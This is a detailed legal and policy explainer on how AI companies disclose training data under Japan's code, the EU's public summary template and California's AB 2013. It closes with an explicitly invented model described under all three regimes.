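The code doesn't compel companies to reveal sensitive information such as trade secrets, but a company that can't disclose part of an item under Principle 1 should publish the reason.

It is less clear how good the explanation has to be. The Japan Association of New Economy complained to the Cabinet Office that the draft gave no clear standard, and asked for collections of good examples of both complying and explaining. The specimen sheet contains only one example of an explanation. In it, a company that licenses the model it uses from a third party discloses that the licence exists but withholds the licensor's name, because the contract requires confidentiality and the matter is central to its business.

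This explanation is reasonable in some ways. The reader learns that the company didn't build everything itself and knows exactly what is missing. The contractual reason is also specific, although the company chose to sign the contract. The business reason is weaker, since an AI company could use it to withhold almost anything about its model or data.

Leaving out the developer's name could also cause trouble later. Under Principle 2, a company that can't answer a litigant's question about training data should name the developer of the underlying model, which may be the firm that the specimen keeps anonymous. In theory, a company can withhold the name publicly and still give it to a litigant, because disclosure under Principle 1 is public, whereas a litigant under Principle 2 promises to use the answer only for a stated purpose. But an ordinary confidentiality clause would forbid naming the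 developer in either case. A company that wants to follow both principles should therefore negotiate an exception before it signs.

In general, a company that doesn't follow one of the code's principles should make sufficient efforts to win the understanding of rights holders and users. It can explain, for example, that the principle doesn't fit technical reality, but pointing to a clause in its terms of service that limits disclosure isn't enough. If a company has accepted the code but discloses almost nothing in practice because of such a clause, it has to explain why it wrote the clause.

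Sekiguchi (2026), in *Japan's AI code puts 'explain' to the test*, judged that the final code defined more fully what it means to explain. The rule on terms of service supports this judgment, because it blocks an easy way for companies to accept the code and then deprive it of effect. But companies still have little guidance on the individual items of Principle 1 beyond the licence example.

渡邉 advises a company that withholds a trade secret to outline whatever it can without revealing the secret, state why it is withholding the rest and tell readers where to send questions. Writing only "this is a trade secret" is a poor explanation. For example, the company could disclose that it licensed text from two newspaper publishers whose names its contracts keep confidential. A company that considers disclosure technically impossible should specify which information it can't check and why, and what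 it could check instead. 渡邉 also recommends that senior management review the wording, because an explanation commits the company to a public position on its risks and its plans for improvement.

Finally, the code asks everyone to refrain from "immediately criticizing" a company solely because it hasn't disclosed some of the items. This is sensible, because otherwise a company that answered most of the items could attract more complaints than a rival that ignored the code, which would encourage other companies to ignore it too. But the government has left it to readers to judge the disclosures, so asking them to hold back weakens the main pressure on companies to write good ones. The request doesn't cover criticism of a bad explanation, a false answer or a mostly blank page. A rights holder who finds one item missing can ask the company why, and has fair grounds to complain if it doesn't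 give a reason.

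## How to fill in the EU summary of training content

A company must use a standard form for its EU summary, whereas the Japanese code lets each company choose the layout. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the form a "common minimal baseline", so a company can add information but can't skip a required field.

How much detail a company has to give depends on where its training data came from. It has to name large public datasets and the websites that supplied the most content, but not the publishers that sold it licences. It never has to list individual works.

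### Section 1: the company, the model and the amount of data

The company starts with its name and contact details. If it is based outside the EU, it also gives the name and contact details of its authorised representative in the EU. It then gives the exact model version and the date that version went on the EU market. If the model is a modification of another model already on the EU market, the company names the original and links to its summary, if there is one. The modified model's summary may cover only the data added in the modification, so readers may need the original's summary as well.

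Next, the company ticks the kinds of content it used (the form calls them "modalities") and picks a size range for each. It measures the data after cleaning and filtering and can leave out datasets that change constantly. The ranges come from the fillable version of the form, the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025).

| | Smallest range | Middle range | Largest range |
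|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

These ranges are so broad that a company that trained on 2 billion tokens ticks the same box as one that trained on 9 trillion. The soundtrack of a video counts as video, so a record label can't assume that a company that reports little audio used little music.

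The company also describes the types of content in general terms, such as "fiction" or "press publications". It gives the month it last collected data, states whether the model keeps learning from new data, and describes the languages covered, especially the EU's official ones. It only needs to add other characteristics, such as the regions the data came from, if the information is readily available and relevant.

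### Section 2: where the data came from

| Source | Must name | Can describe generally | Can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Each "large" dataset, with a link if there is one | Smaller datasets | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Only the kinds of content | – | Licensors, works and amounts |
| Other private datasets | The main ones that are publicly known | The rest | Names that aren't publicly known |
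| Crawled data | Crawlers and the top domain names | Crawler behaviour, types of site and content | Other domain names, individual pages |
| User data | Only the kinds of content | The services that collected it | Personal information |
| Synthetic data | General-purpose models on the market that produced it | Other models that produced it | Uses of AI only to clean or label data |
| Other sources | – | The sources and the data | Titles of works |

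A **public dataset** is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of one kind, such as text, that the company used for training. If a company trained on 10 trillion tokens from public text datasets, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. A collection of 200,000 pirated novels, at 150,000 tokens each, comes to 30 billion tokens, or 0.3%. The company could describe it in general terms without naming it, even though novelists would care about it more than almost anything else in the training data.

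The company can't split up a dataset to get under the threshold. If it used only part of a large dataset, it explains in general terms how it chose that part. The list can include at most 33 datasets, since each must make up more than 3% of the same total.

For **data licensed from rights holders**, the company states only whether it has commercial licences and which kinds of content they cover. The European Commission reasons that little disclosure is needed because the rights holders are parties to the agreements. This makes sense for a newspaper that negotiated its own deal, but the category also includes licences from collecting societies and content aggregators, which license many people's work at once. A photographer whose agency licensed its whole archive may never have seen the contract.

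**Other private datasets** include those from data brokers and private databases. The company names the main ones only if they are publicly known, so a broker and its customer can keep a dataset's name out of the summary by not publicising it. The company must still describe the dataset's content in general terms.

For **user data**, the company answers yes or no on whether it trained on people's interactions with its AI models and whether it trained on data from its other services, such as email or social media. It then describes those services. This category excludes data that a customer supplied to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose.

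The part on **synthetic data** closes a possible loophole. A company could train a private model on novels, have that model write millions of stories, and then train its public model only on those stories. It would then have to provide information about the private model. This includes a general description of the private model's training data, if known, to the extent needed to let rights holders exercise their rights or to stop companies from evading the rest of the form.

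**Other sources** include material the company digitised itself and data labelled by people it hired. A company that bought and scanned a million paper books would describe them here in a short narrative, without listing their titles.

**Crawled data** requires the most work. As under the Japanese code, the company names each crawler that it or a contractor used. It also gives each crawler's purpose and the months in which it collected data, and describes how the crawlers handled paywalls, robots.txt and captchas (tests meant to keep out automated visitors). It must also give a "comprehensive" description of the content and the types of site, such as news sites, forums or government portals.

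These requirements apply only to crawling by the company or on its behalf. Many companies also use Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. A ready-made copy of that archive counts as a public dataset on the form, so a company that trained only on Common Crawl would have to name it but not list domain names. A publisher could look up its own site in Common Crawl's index, but wouldn't know whether the company had filtered out its pages.

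### The list of crawled domain names

For many rights holders, the most useful part of the summary is the list of domains that supplied the most content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company lists the top 10% of the domains it scraped. Small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Companies rank domains by the size of the content scraped, and the form covers only content they used for training.

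Suppose that a large firm and a small firm each trained on content from 2 million domains:

- The large firm lists 10% of 2,000,000, which is 200,000 domains.
- For the small firm, 5% would be 100,000 domains. This is more than 1,000, so it lists 1,000.

The small firm therefore lists only one domain in every 2,000. The 1,000-domain limit applies to any small firm that uses more than 20,000 domains, so nearly all small firms that crawl the web on a large scale will list exactly 1,000. A small firm that uses 10,000 domains would list 500, while a large firm that uses the same number would list 1,000.

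The lists cover a bigger share of the content than of the domains, because some sites are far larger than others. As a rough model, suppose that the second-largest site supplied half as much content as the largest, the third-largest a third as much, and so on. The share of content that comes from the top *k* of *n* domains is then

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*).

With 2 million domains, the large firm's list would cover about 85% of the content and the small firm's about 50%. Real crawls will differ, but the calculation shows how a list can omit 90% of the sites and still cover most of the content. The omitted sites are the small ones, such as an illustrator's portfolio or a village newspaper.

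#### What a site owner can infer

An owner who finds their site on the list knows that the company scraped it and used at least some of the content for training, but not which pages it used or how many. If they had opted out before the collection period began, they have a good reason to ask the company why it scraped the site.

If the site isn't on the list, there are several possible explanations:

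- The company never scraped the site.
- It scraped the site but discarded the content before training.
- It used the content, but there was too little to make the list.
- It got the content another way, for example from a public dataset, a data broker or a copy on another site.

An owner can't distinguish these using the summary alone, although the European Commission recommends that companies voluntarily answer rights holders' questions about unlisted domains.

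If the list is accurate, the company used no more scraped content from an unlisted site than from any listed site. For example, if a newspaper with fifty years of articles online found a small hobby blog on the list but not its own site, it could be fairly confident that the company hadn't scraped and used its whole archive, unless the blog was listed because of its videos.

#### Choices the form leaves open

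That exception arises because the form doesn't specify how to measure size. An hour of video takes up more storage than thousands of articles, so if a company ranked all its sources together by bytes, the list could leave out newspapers in favor of video sites. The form calls for a list that is "representative" across kinds of content. The most natural way to do this is to rank text, image, audio and video sources separately and list the top 10% of each, with a note explaining the method.

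The form also causes problems by requiring the "top and second-level domain", such as example.com. If thousands of writers have blogs on one hosting platform, the company would list only the platform's domain, and none of the writers could tell whether the company had scraped their blog. Read literally, the rule would also reduce example.co.uk to "co.uk", which covers millions of unrelated sites, so it is sensible to list the full name.

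The company can put the list in the form or supply it as a downloadable file. A file is the only practical choice for 200,000 names, and a plain text file would let owners search for their site in seconds.

### Section 3: opt-outs and illegal content

The company first states whether it has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes commitments to respect copyright opt-outs. Even if it has signed, it also describes what it did to respect opt-outs before and during data collection, including which opt-out protocols it honoured. For datasets it got from others, it states which protocols those suppliers honoured.

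A good answer covers more than robots.txt, because some rights holders put their opt-out in a file's metadata or a site's terms of use and need to know whether the company looked there.

There is still no agreement on which opt-out methods companies should have to honour. In *Copyright & AI*, an article on a technology-industry policy site, Wham (2026) urged the Commission to avoid "flawed" opt-outs and support international standardisation. Until there is an agreed standard, a company should name each protocol it honours, because a phrase like "industry-standard opt-outs" does not show which protocols it means.

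The company then describes in general terms how it avoided or removed illegal content, for example with blacklists, keywords or automated classifiers. Illegal content includes child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised copies of protected works. The company can keep the details of its methods secret, so a rights holder may learn that the company blocked pirate sites but not which ones. This part of the summary doesn't cover filtering done only to make the model more capable.

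### Where to publish and when to update

The company must publish the summary by the day it places the model on the EU market. The summary should be clearly visible on the company's official website and name the models it covers. The company should also publish it wherever it distributes the model to the public, such as a repository for open models.

If the company trains the model further on data that changes the summary's content, it updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is "materially significant". The European Commission doesn't define this phrase. A company could presumably leave a few thousand extra forum posts until the next six-month update, but probably not its first large video dataset. Each update shows its date, and the form has a space for links to earlier versions, so readers can see what changed. The Japanese code calls for a review only once a year.

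Several models can share one summary if every entry would be identical. If the entries differ but the models are all based on the same original model, the summary for each later version can cover only the extra training data and link to the original model's summary. This saves the company work, but a reader may have to combine two or three summaries to learn what data was used to train one chatbot.

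### Why the form doesn't require a list of works

According to the AI Act's preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The European Commission takes this to mean that a company must cover every type of source but needn't identify specific works. In the Commission's view, a list of works would go beyond the "summary" that Article 53 requires.

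The Commission's other reason is to protect trade secrets. Under the preamble, the form should take account of them, and knowing the mix of sources a company chose could help competitors copy its model. The Commission therefore requires specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights. It asks for more detail about public datasets, which anyone can already inspect, and doesn't ask for the exact mix of sources.

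The first reason is a convincing argument against requiring a list of works, because such a list is hard to call a summary. It is a weaker argument for leaving out 90% of domain names. A complete list of domains would be longer but no more technical, and the Commission gives no calculation to show why 10% is the right share. The trade-secret argument is more relevant to domain names, since a full list would reveal more about which sites a company considered worth keeping.

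#### Documents the model consults while answering

Unlike the Japanese code, the EU summary leaves out documents used in RAG, unless the model actively learns from them. This follows a literal reading of Article 53, which refers only to content used for "training". The European Commission acknowledges that such documents may significantly influence a model's output and matter to rights holders, so companies can disclose them in the optional fields.

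A pending case before the EU's Court of Justice shows why this omission matters to publishers. Like Company sued Google in Hungary over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles. Advocate General Szpunar gave the Court his non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026 (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). He treated the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. He found the questions about the chatbot's answers relevant, and considered RAG an online use of a press publication.

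If the Court agrees, press publishers' clearest claim could be over RAG, which the summary doesn't have to mention. The case also shows why the domain list is useful, since a publisher whose site appeared on it would have the kind of evidence that was missing here.

#### The dispute over the level of detail

Rights holders' organisations rejected the form within a week. IFPI, the recording industry's federation, published the *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025) on behalf of 40 organisations. The statement said the form would not give "sufficient" transparency about most of the copyright works used in training. The signatories, who included authors, musicians, film producers and news publishers, complained that the Commission had largely ignored their feedback. They pointed out that lawmakers had written the duty specifically to help rights holders enforce their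 rights.

This criticism is fair for people whose work is on small sites or in licensed archives, who often can't learn anything specific from the form. It is too sweeping for owners of large sites, who can search for their domain in a large firm's list. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* makes a narrower criticism, that the form provides "transparency in aggregate" and has uncertain practical value for licensing. A list of domains can help a publisher start a negotiation, but the publisher will find it hard to set a price without knowing how many of its articles a company used.

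The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a non-binding resolution of 10 March, went much further. In the preamble, the Parliament calls for an itemised list of all copyright-protected content used in training, and for the same transparency about RAG. It also asserts there that merely identifying the content a company used doesn't reveal a trade secret. If a company hasn't met these transparency requirements, the Parliament wants courts to presume that it used a work unless it proves otherwise.

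A complete list of copyright works would be very hard to compile. Copyright arises without registration, so a company has no register to check billions of web pages against. A list of web addresses would be much easier to produce for a company that kept its crawling records, and readers could use it to answer most of the same questions. The form already invites companies to add addresses voluntarily.

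AI companies' strongest argument against such a list is that it would show competitors how to assemble the same training data. This is more persuasive for a list of addresses than for a list of domains, since addresses would show which pages the company kept after filtering. Defending the Commission's compromise, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen called the form an "easy-to-use document" and a step towards transparent AI, as IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* (2025) reported. Ease of use helps small firms, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the form leaves out what rights holders most want to know.

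### Whether the Commission has revised the form

The Commission promised in July 2025 to monitor how the form worked and to review it where necessary, possibly before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. In late August 2026, its French-language page for the form, *Avis explicatif et modèle pour le résumé public du contenu* (2025), still offered only the July 2025 version.

In March, the European Parliament urged the Commission to keep improving the form with AI companies and other interested groups, and to update it regularly. The Commission has since consulted on copyright more broadly. According to *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), the think tank Open Future's contribution to that consultation, the Commission's stated aims are to improve creators' pay and make it easier for AI companies to access protected content. Changes to copyright law could eventually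 affect the form, but those aims don't include changing how much detail it requires.

Companies should therefore keep using the 2025 form. They shouldn't wait for a revision before completing it, because the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

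## How to write the documentation California requires

Section 3111 of California's Civil Code requires companies to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve items. The state provides no form, so companies choose the layout and length.

### A law for consumers

Assemblymember Irwin wanted the law to help people decide whether to trust an AI system, compare it with competing systems and work around its weaknesses. Her statement appears in *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee was thinking of businesses that buy AI products and people who give up sensitive personal information in exchange for a service.

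This purpose explains why California requires developers to disclose whether the data include personal information and how the data serve the system's purpose, neither of which the Japanese code or the EU template covers. It also explains why AB 2013 doesn't require the names of crawlers or websites, which matter far more to a publisher than to someone choosing a chatbot. Copyright was a secondary concern. *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a later analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, mentions it alongside bias, privacy and false outputs.

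Supporters compare the documentation to an ingredient label. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), a court filing defending the law, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and its allies argue that parents, for example, care whether a chatbot on their child's phone was trained on datasets known to contain child pornography.

According to the Assembly committee, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that little can be learned from training data about how well a model will do a particular job. The objection is fair about quality, because a buyer would learn more by testing the system. But it doesn't answer the privacy argument, since someone may refuse to use a counselling app trained on other people's sessions even if its advice is good.

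### The twelve items

| | Item | What the company discloses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources or owners | Where the datasets came from, or who owns them |
| 2 | Purpose | How the datasets help the system do what it is meant to do |
| 3 | Number of data points | The amount of data, in ranges if the company prefers, with estimates for datasets that keep changing |
| 4 | Types of data points | The types of labels used, or the data's general characteristics if there are no labels |
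| 5 | Intellectual property | Whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data, or all of it is in the public domain |
| 6 | Purchase or licence | Whether the company bought or licensed the datasets |
| 7 | Personal information | Whether the datasets include any |
| 8 | Aggregate consumer information | Whether the datasets include statistics about groups of consumers |
| 9 | Cleaning | Whether the company cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and why |
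| 10 | Collection period | When the data were collected, and whether collection is continuing |
| 11 | First use | When development of the system first used the datasets |
| 12 | Synthetic data | Whether development used or still uses synthetic data; the reason is optional |

Because of the "or" in item 1, a company that licensed a photo archive through a broker could name the broker as the source and leave out the photographers' agency that owns the archive. Even that may reveal more than the EU summary, which can leave out licensors altogether.

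**Item 2** is easy to complete for a specialised system. The law firm Weil's *AI Transparency Data Disclosures* (2025) gives the example of guitar recordings that help a system create music in particular genres. The item is less useful for a general chatbot, because almost any text helps a model that is meant to discuss everything. The bill originally covered all kinds of AI, including systems that assess job applicants, for which the link between data and purpose would have been more revealing.

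The statute doesn't define a "data point" for **item 3**. A company with a trillion tokens of text could report a trillion data points if it counts tokens, or a billion if it counts pages of 1,000 tokens, so it should state the unit. Weil suggests tokens for text, the number of images, and hours of video. It also suggests "over 1,000,000 data points" as a possible range for a dataset that keeps changing, but that range would be almost uninformative for a large language model.

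For **item 4**, a company that trained on labelled animal photos could state that the labels name the species. For unlabelled text, it could say that the text includes fiction, news articles and source code.

Almost every company that crawls the web must answer yes to the copyright question in **item 5**, because copyright arises automatically. The answer is the same whether the data includes pirated novels or freely licensed encyclopedia articles. **Item 6** adds a little information, since data that a company neither bought nor licensed must have come from another source, such as its own crawler or its users.

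#### Personal information

**Item 7** uses the definition of personal information in California's privacy law, which covers information that identifies a person or household or could reasonably be linked to one. This includes browsing history, location data and voice recordings as well as names. The law excludes much information that is lawfully public, so a company might argue that public social media posts don't count. Answering yes and explaining that the information was public would be more helpful.

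If nearly every large chatbot's documentation has a "yes" here, the answer won't help anyone choose between them. It also doesn't tell people whether their own information was used. To find out, they would need to be able to query the dataset, which no current policy requires (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*).

**Item 8** covers information about groups, with individual identities removed, such as the share of a shop's customers who buy decaffeinated coffee. It doesn't cover individual records with the names taken out. Those records may not count as personal information either, if nobody can reasonably link them to a person. A company that trained on a million anonymised customer-service calls could therefore answer no to both item 8 and the item on personal information, although customers might well want to know about the calls.

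#### Cleaning, dates and synthetic data

For **item 9**, Weil gives the example of a dataset filtered for profanity to maintain a platform's standards. The statute doesn't require developers to disclose how well the filter worked, though a buyer might want to know.

The collection period in **item 10** gives consumers a rough idea of how current a model's knowledge is. It can also help rights holders. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that an illustrator may learn of a dataset and a collection period to check, though the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. If the period ended before the illustrator posted a drawing, that dataset can't contain it.

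The dates of first use in **item 11** are less obviously useful to consumers, but they show a rights holder that the company had a dataset by a certain time. They may be hard to find for older systems, and the Assembly committee acknowledged that companies might have no record of them. The June 2024 version of the bill would have let developers of older systems rely on information reasonably available to them, but the enacted section has no such allowance. A company with missing records should give its best estimate and explain the gap.

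The list includes synthetic data (**item 12**) partly because of "model collapse", in which models trained on their own outputs amplify their errors until the results are useless. The Assembly committee also worried that synthetic data could introduce bias. Answering only "yes" doesn't distinguish a model trained mostly on its own outputs from one that used a few thousand artificial examples to improve safety, so a company should include the optional explanation of why it used the data.

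Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3110* unusually defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. A company that had a model write maths problems without giving it any examples could argue that it used no seed data. That would be a poor reason to deny using synthetic data generation, since the model learned to write those problems from somebody's data.

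#### Which datasets count

Under section 3110, "training" includes testing, validating and fine-tuning. A company that tests its chatbot on a set of exam questions therefore has to cover those questions in its documentation, even if the model never learned from them. The definition doesn't mention documents retrieved through RAG, which are probably outside the law unless the company also trains or tests on them.

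In *Scouting the battlefield*, the lawyer Haas (2025) points out an inconsistency in California's law. Developers must post documentation about the data used to "train" a system, but the summary they post must cover datasets "used in the development" of the system, which could include more data. If a company uses a private model trained on novels to write training data for a public chatbot, the chatbot isn't trained directly on the novels, but the company has arguably used them in the chatbot's development. Listing the novels is safer and would give consumers a better idea of where the chatbot's writing came from.

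According to Weil, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model describes only the data it used itself. The statute supports this reading because it refers to data "used by the developer". The hypothetical Osaka firm that fine-tuned an open model would describe its building manuals and trade articles, but not the 15 trillion tokens used to train the original model.

### How much detail a "high-level summary" needs

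The statute doesn't define a "high-level summary", and the law firm Goodwin (2026) found no official guidance on how to satisfy the law without revealing trade secrets. The AI company xAI has sued the state, arguing in part that the law is too vague.

The main uncertainty is whether a company can answer each item once for all its data. Suppose it trained a chatbot on a web crawl, a licensed news archive and its customers' conversations. On a narrow reading, it could list "public websites, licensed data and user data" as its sources and state that its datasets include copyrighted material and personal information. On a broad reading, it would have to answer separately for each dataset, and customers would learn that their conversations were one source of the personal information.

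The bill's history favours the narrow reading. It originally called for a description of "each dataset". The Assembly committee proposed replacing this with a high-level summary of "the datasets", because a company's answers could together let competitors infer exactly what data it had used, even if each answer was harmless by itself. Lawmakers loosened several individual items later:

| Bill in June 2024 | Enacted law |
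|---|---|
| A clear definition of each category of data point, with its format and sample values | The types of labels, or general characteristics |
| A description of any cleaning or modification | Whether there was any, and its purpose |
| Dates of first and last use | Dates of first use |

In the final text, six of the twelve items begin with "whether", which suggests that a yes or no is often enough.

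The statute's list of topics supports the broad reading. The law firm Jones Walker observes that this list makes the summary requirement more specific than it might sound. Haas argues that very short answers would defeat the law's purpose. If a company bought several datasets through a broker and named only the broker, consumers still wouldn't know what the model was trained on. He expects the legislative record to persuade most courts to require more disclosure, although companies could reply that courts needn't consult that record where the wording is clear.

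Haas is probably right that a company can't satisfy the law with uninformative answers. But the same record shows that lawmakers removed the words "each dataset", so it seems unlikely to support a duty to answer for every dataset separately.

Weil's template offers a sensible middle course. A company with only a few datasets answers for each one, and a company with many datasets groups similar ones, such as recordings of English and Spanish speech. The datasets in each group need to be similar in the ways the items cover. If a company grouped its web crawl with its licensed archive, readers couldn't tell which data it had paid for.

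Answering all twelve items fully may not be enough, because the statute introduces the list with "including, but not limited to". Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that this left companies unsure what lawmakers expected. Haas thinks plaintiffs could use the phrase to argue that a company should have disclosed something not on the list. Since no company can comply with an unlimited list, its best protection is to answer the twelve items properly and add any facts needed to keep the answers from misleading.

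The lack of a form is a problem for readers too. Oakland Privacy, a group that supported the bill, warned the Assembly committee that without rules on format, only trained engineers might understand the disclosures. Shen and colleagues add that the lack of a form makes compliance very hard to monitor, and the companies' first postings varied greatly in detail. A company can help at almost no cost by writing in plain language and numbering its answers in the order of the statute.

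### When to post and when to renew

California sets no regular schedule for updates, unlike Japan and the EU. A company has to post the documentation before it releases a new system or a substantial modification.

For example, fine-tuning a general chatbot on thousands of tax guides so that it can prepare tax returns would count as a substantial modification, because the chatbot can now do something important that it couldn't do well before. The company must update its documentation before the launch. If the company only fixes a bug that crashed the app on older phones, without changing the model or its data, it probably doesn't need to post anything.

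Whether a modification is substantial depends on how much it changes the system's functionality or performance, and such changes don't always involve the training data. Adding web search to a chatbot could be a substantial modification even if the company doesn't retrain the model. The company would then have to post the documentation again, though its contents might be the same as before.

Authors have more reason to worry about the opposite case, in which a company retrains its model on another million books and it performs about the same. Retraining can be a substantial modification, but on the more natural reading of the statute it counts only if it materially changes the system. The company could then argue that it doesn't have to mention the books until its next major release. It would be safer for the company to update its documentation whenever it releases a retrained model, since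 adding a few lines is much easier than arguing over what is "material".

The statute also doesn't expressly require companies to keep old versions of the page online. If a company overwrites its page with each release, an author who suspects that a 2024 model was trained on her novel may find only a description of the 2026 model's data. Companies can avoid this by dating each version and leaving the earlier ones online.

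## One model described under all three sets of rules

The differences in detail are easiest to see on a single model. The one below is invented, and so are the company and its suppliers. It is a text-and-image model that a large company trained from scratch and released in Japan, the EU and California in March 2026. After filtering, the company had data from six sources:

- **Web crawl:** 6 trillion tokens of text and 400 million images, which the company's own crawler, Cbot, collected from 1.5 million domains.
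- **Public dataset:** 3 trillion tokens from Dataset D, a free collection of web pages. The company used only the pages in English, French and Japanese.
- **News archive:** 5 billion tokens of articles, licensed directly from Newspaper N.
- **Broker data:** 50 million captioned photographs bought from Broker B, which had gathered them from public social media accounts. The sale isn't publicly known.
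- **Users' chats:** 20 billion tokens of conversations with the company's chatbot. Collection continues.
- **Synthetic data:** 100 billion tokens of maths problems. The company generated them by running Model M, another company's open model, on sample problems its staff had written.

The table gives the shortest entry for each source that would probably meet each rule.

| Source | Japanese code | EU summary | AB 2013 |
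|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Web crawl: conducted. Cbot, collecting since January 2024, to improve the model. | Cbot, to collect training data; obeys robots.txt, paywalls and captchas. January 2024 to November 2025. Text and images. A paragraph on the sites and content. A file of domain names. | Public websites. Over 1 trillion tokens of text; over 100 million images. Not bought or licensed. Personal information: yes. Collected since January 2024, continuing; first used February 2025. |
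| Public dataset | Uses Dataset D. | Dataset D (link). Text. English, French and Japanese pages only. | Dataset D. Over 1 trillion tokens of web text. Not bought or licensed. Personal information: yes. Collected 2015 to 2024; first used January 2025. |
| News archive | Private dataset: obtained through licence agreement. | Licences from rights holders: yes. Text. | Newspaper N. Over 1 billion tokens of articles. Licensed. Personal information: yes. Collected 2025; first used June 2025. |
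| Broker data | Private dataset: bought from a third party. | Other private datasets: yes. Images and text. Photographs with English captions, including personal data and copyright works. | Broker B. Over 10 million photographs, labelled with captions. Bought. Personal information: yes. Collected 2020 to 2024; first used May 2025. |
| Users' chats | Other means: collected from our own service. | Interactions with our models: yes. Our other services: no. Collected through our chatbot. Text. | Our users. Over 10 billion tokens of conversations. Not bought or licensed. Personal information: yes. Collected since March 2024, continuing; first used July 2025. |
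| Synthetic data | Used, to improve mathematics. | Yes. Text. Model M (link to its summary). | Generated by us. Over 10 billion tokens of maths problems. Not bought or licensed. Personal information: no. Synthetic data: yes. Created and first used August 2025. |

California's remaining items cover what the data is for, whether it includes copyrighted material, whether it includes aggregate consumer information, and how and why the company cleaned it. The company can answer each item once for all six sources.

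If the narrow reading of AB 2013 is right, the company could merge the whole California column into a few lines that omit most of the differences between the sources. Shen and colleagues note that critics called California's earlier privacy disclosures, which also had no standard format, "functionally useless".

### What readers learn about each source

Website owners learn most about the web crawl from the EU summary, which lists 150,000 domain names. The Japanese entry names the crawler, which they can look for in their server logs. They learn least from the California page, which identifies neither the crawler nor any site but confirms that the crawl collected personal information.

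All three entries name the **public dataset**, so readers can look up much of the rest themselves. Only the EU entry covers which part the company used, which readers can't look up. A novelist who publishes in Spanish would learn from that entry that the company didn't use her pages from this dataset. The Japanese entry is the least informative, unless the company also names the crawler that built Dataset D. The code covers third-party crawlers that a company uses, but it's unclear whether downloading a finished dataset counts as using one.

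California's law requires the company to disclose the most about the **news archive**, because it covers the source or owner, the size and the dates. The company could try writing "a newspaper publisher" instead of the name, and this might satisfy the law. The EU entry would be the same if the company had licensed forty newspapers instead of one. The Japanese entry is even vaguer, since "licence agreement" doesn't show whether the company dealt with the newspaper or with a middleman.

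The California entry also gives the most information about the **broker data**, though it needn't identify the photographs' owners. The statute's first item is "sources or owners", although Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) summarises it as "sources and owners". California kept the "or" when it amended the section in 2025, according to AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

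In Japan, how much a company discloses about the broker depends on the heading it chooses. The Cabinet Office's example names a data provider under "other means" but not under "private datasets". Broker data fits "private datasets" at least as well, so a company that wants to disclose little will use that heading.

The EU entry depends on the broker's rights. Broker B had no licences from the photographers, so the company has to describe what it bought. If the broker had been entitled to license the photographs on their behalf, the company would only have to answer "yes" and list the kinds of content, so the public learns less about a properly licensed photo library than about an unlicensed one.

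**Users' chats** are clearest in the EU summary, which separates them from data collected through the company's other services. A user of the company's email service would learn that the company hadn't trained on data from that service. California's entry adds the amount and the dates, but only if the company answers for each source separately. The Japanese code doesn't mention user data, and "our own service" is vague. None of the three requires the company to disclose whether users agreed to the training or could refuse it.

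Only the EU entry on **synthetic data** names the model that produced it, Model M. A reader can follow the link to Model M's summary, and Model M's developer can see that another company trained on its outputs. The European Commission expects such entries to help companies understand how others have used their models. The Japanese entry gives the purpose of the synthetic data, which is optional in California. Companies should be careful when copying the purpose from the specimen, because the Cabinet Office's Japanese sheet has "strengthening safety", which the English version translates as "enhanced security".

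### What only one rule requires

Roughly, only the EU asks for a ranking of domains, only Japan covers architecture and protective measures, and only California covers personal information and the amount of data, though most of these distinctions need qualifying.

Only the EU requires **domain names**. The company must select the domains by size but doesn't have to rank them, so it can list its 150,000 names in alphabetical order. A newspaper on the list couldn't tell whether it was the largest source listed or the smallest.

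Only Japan requires a public description of the model's **architecture**. Japan's association of internet providers told the Cabinet Office that it supported the aim of transparency, but that architecture and design specifications are themselves technical intellectual property. The objection would be strong if developers had to publish a full design, but it is weak against the specimen answer, "Transformer architecture", which competitors could have guessed.

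**Protective measures** also appear in the EU summary, but only those that concern the training data. If the company removed two million pirated e-books before training, it would describe how in the EU summary and could mention the removal under California's item on cleaning. The Japanese code also covers what the company does once the model is running, such as filtering outputs, marking them as AI-generated and handling complaints. The EU form leaves measures taken after training to an optional field.

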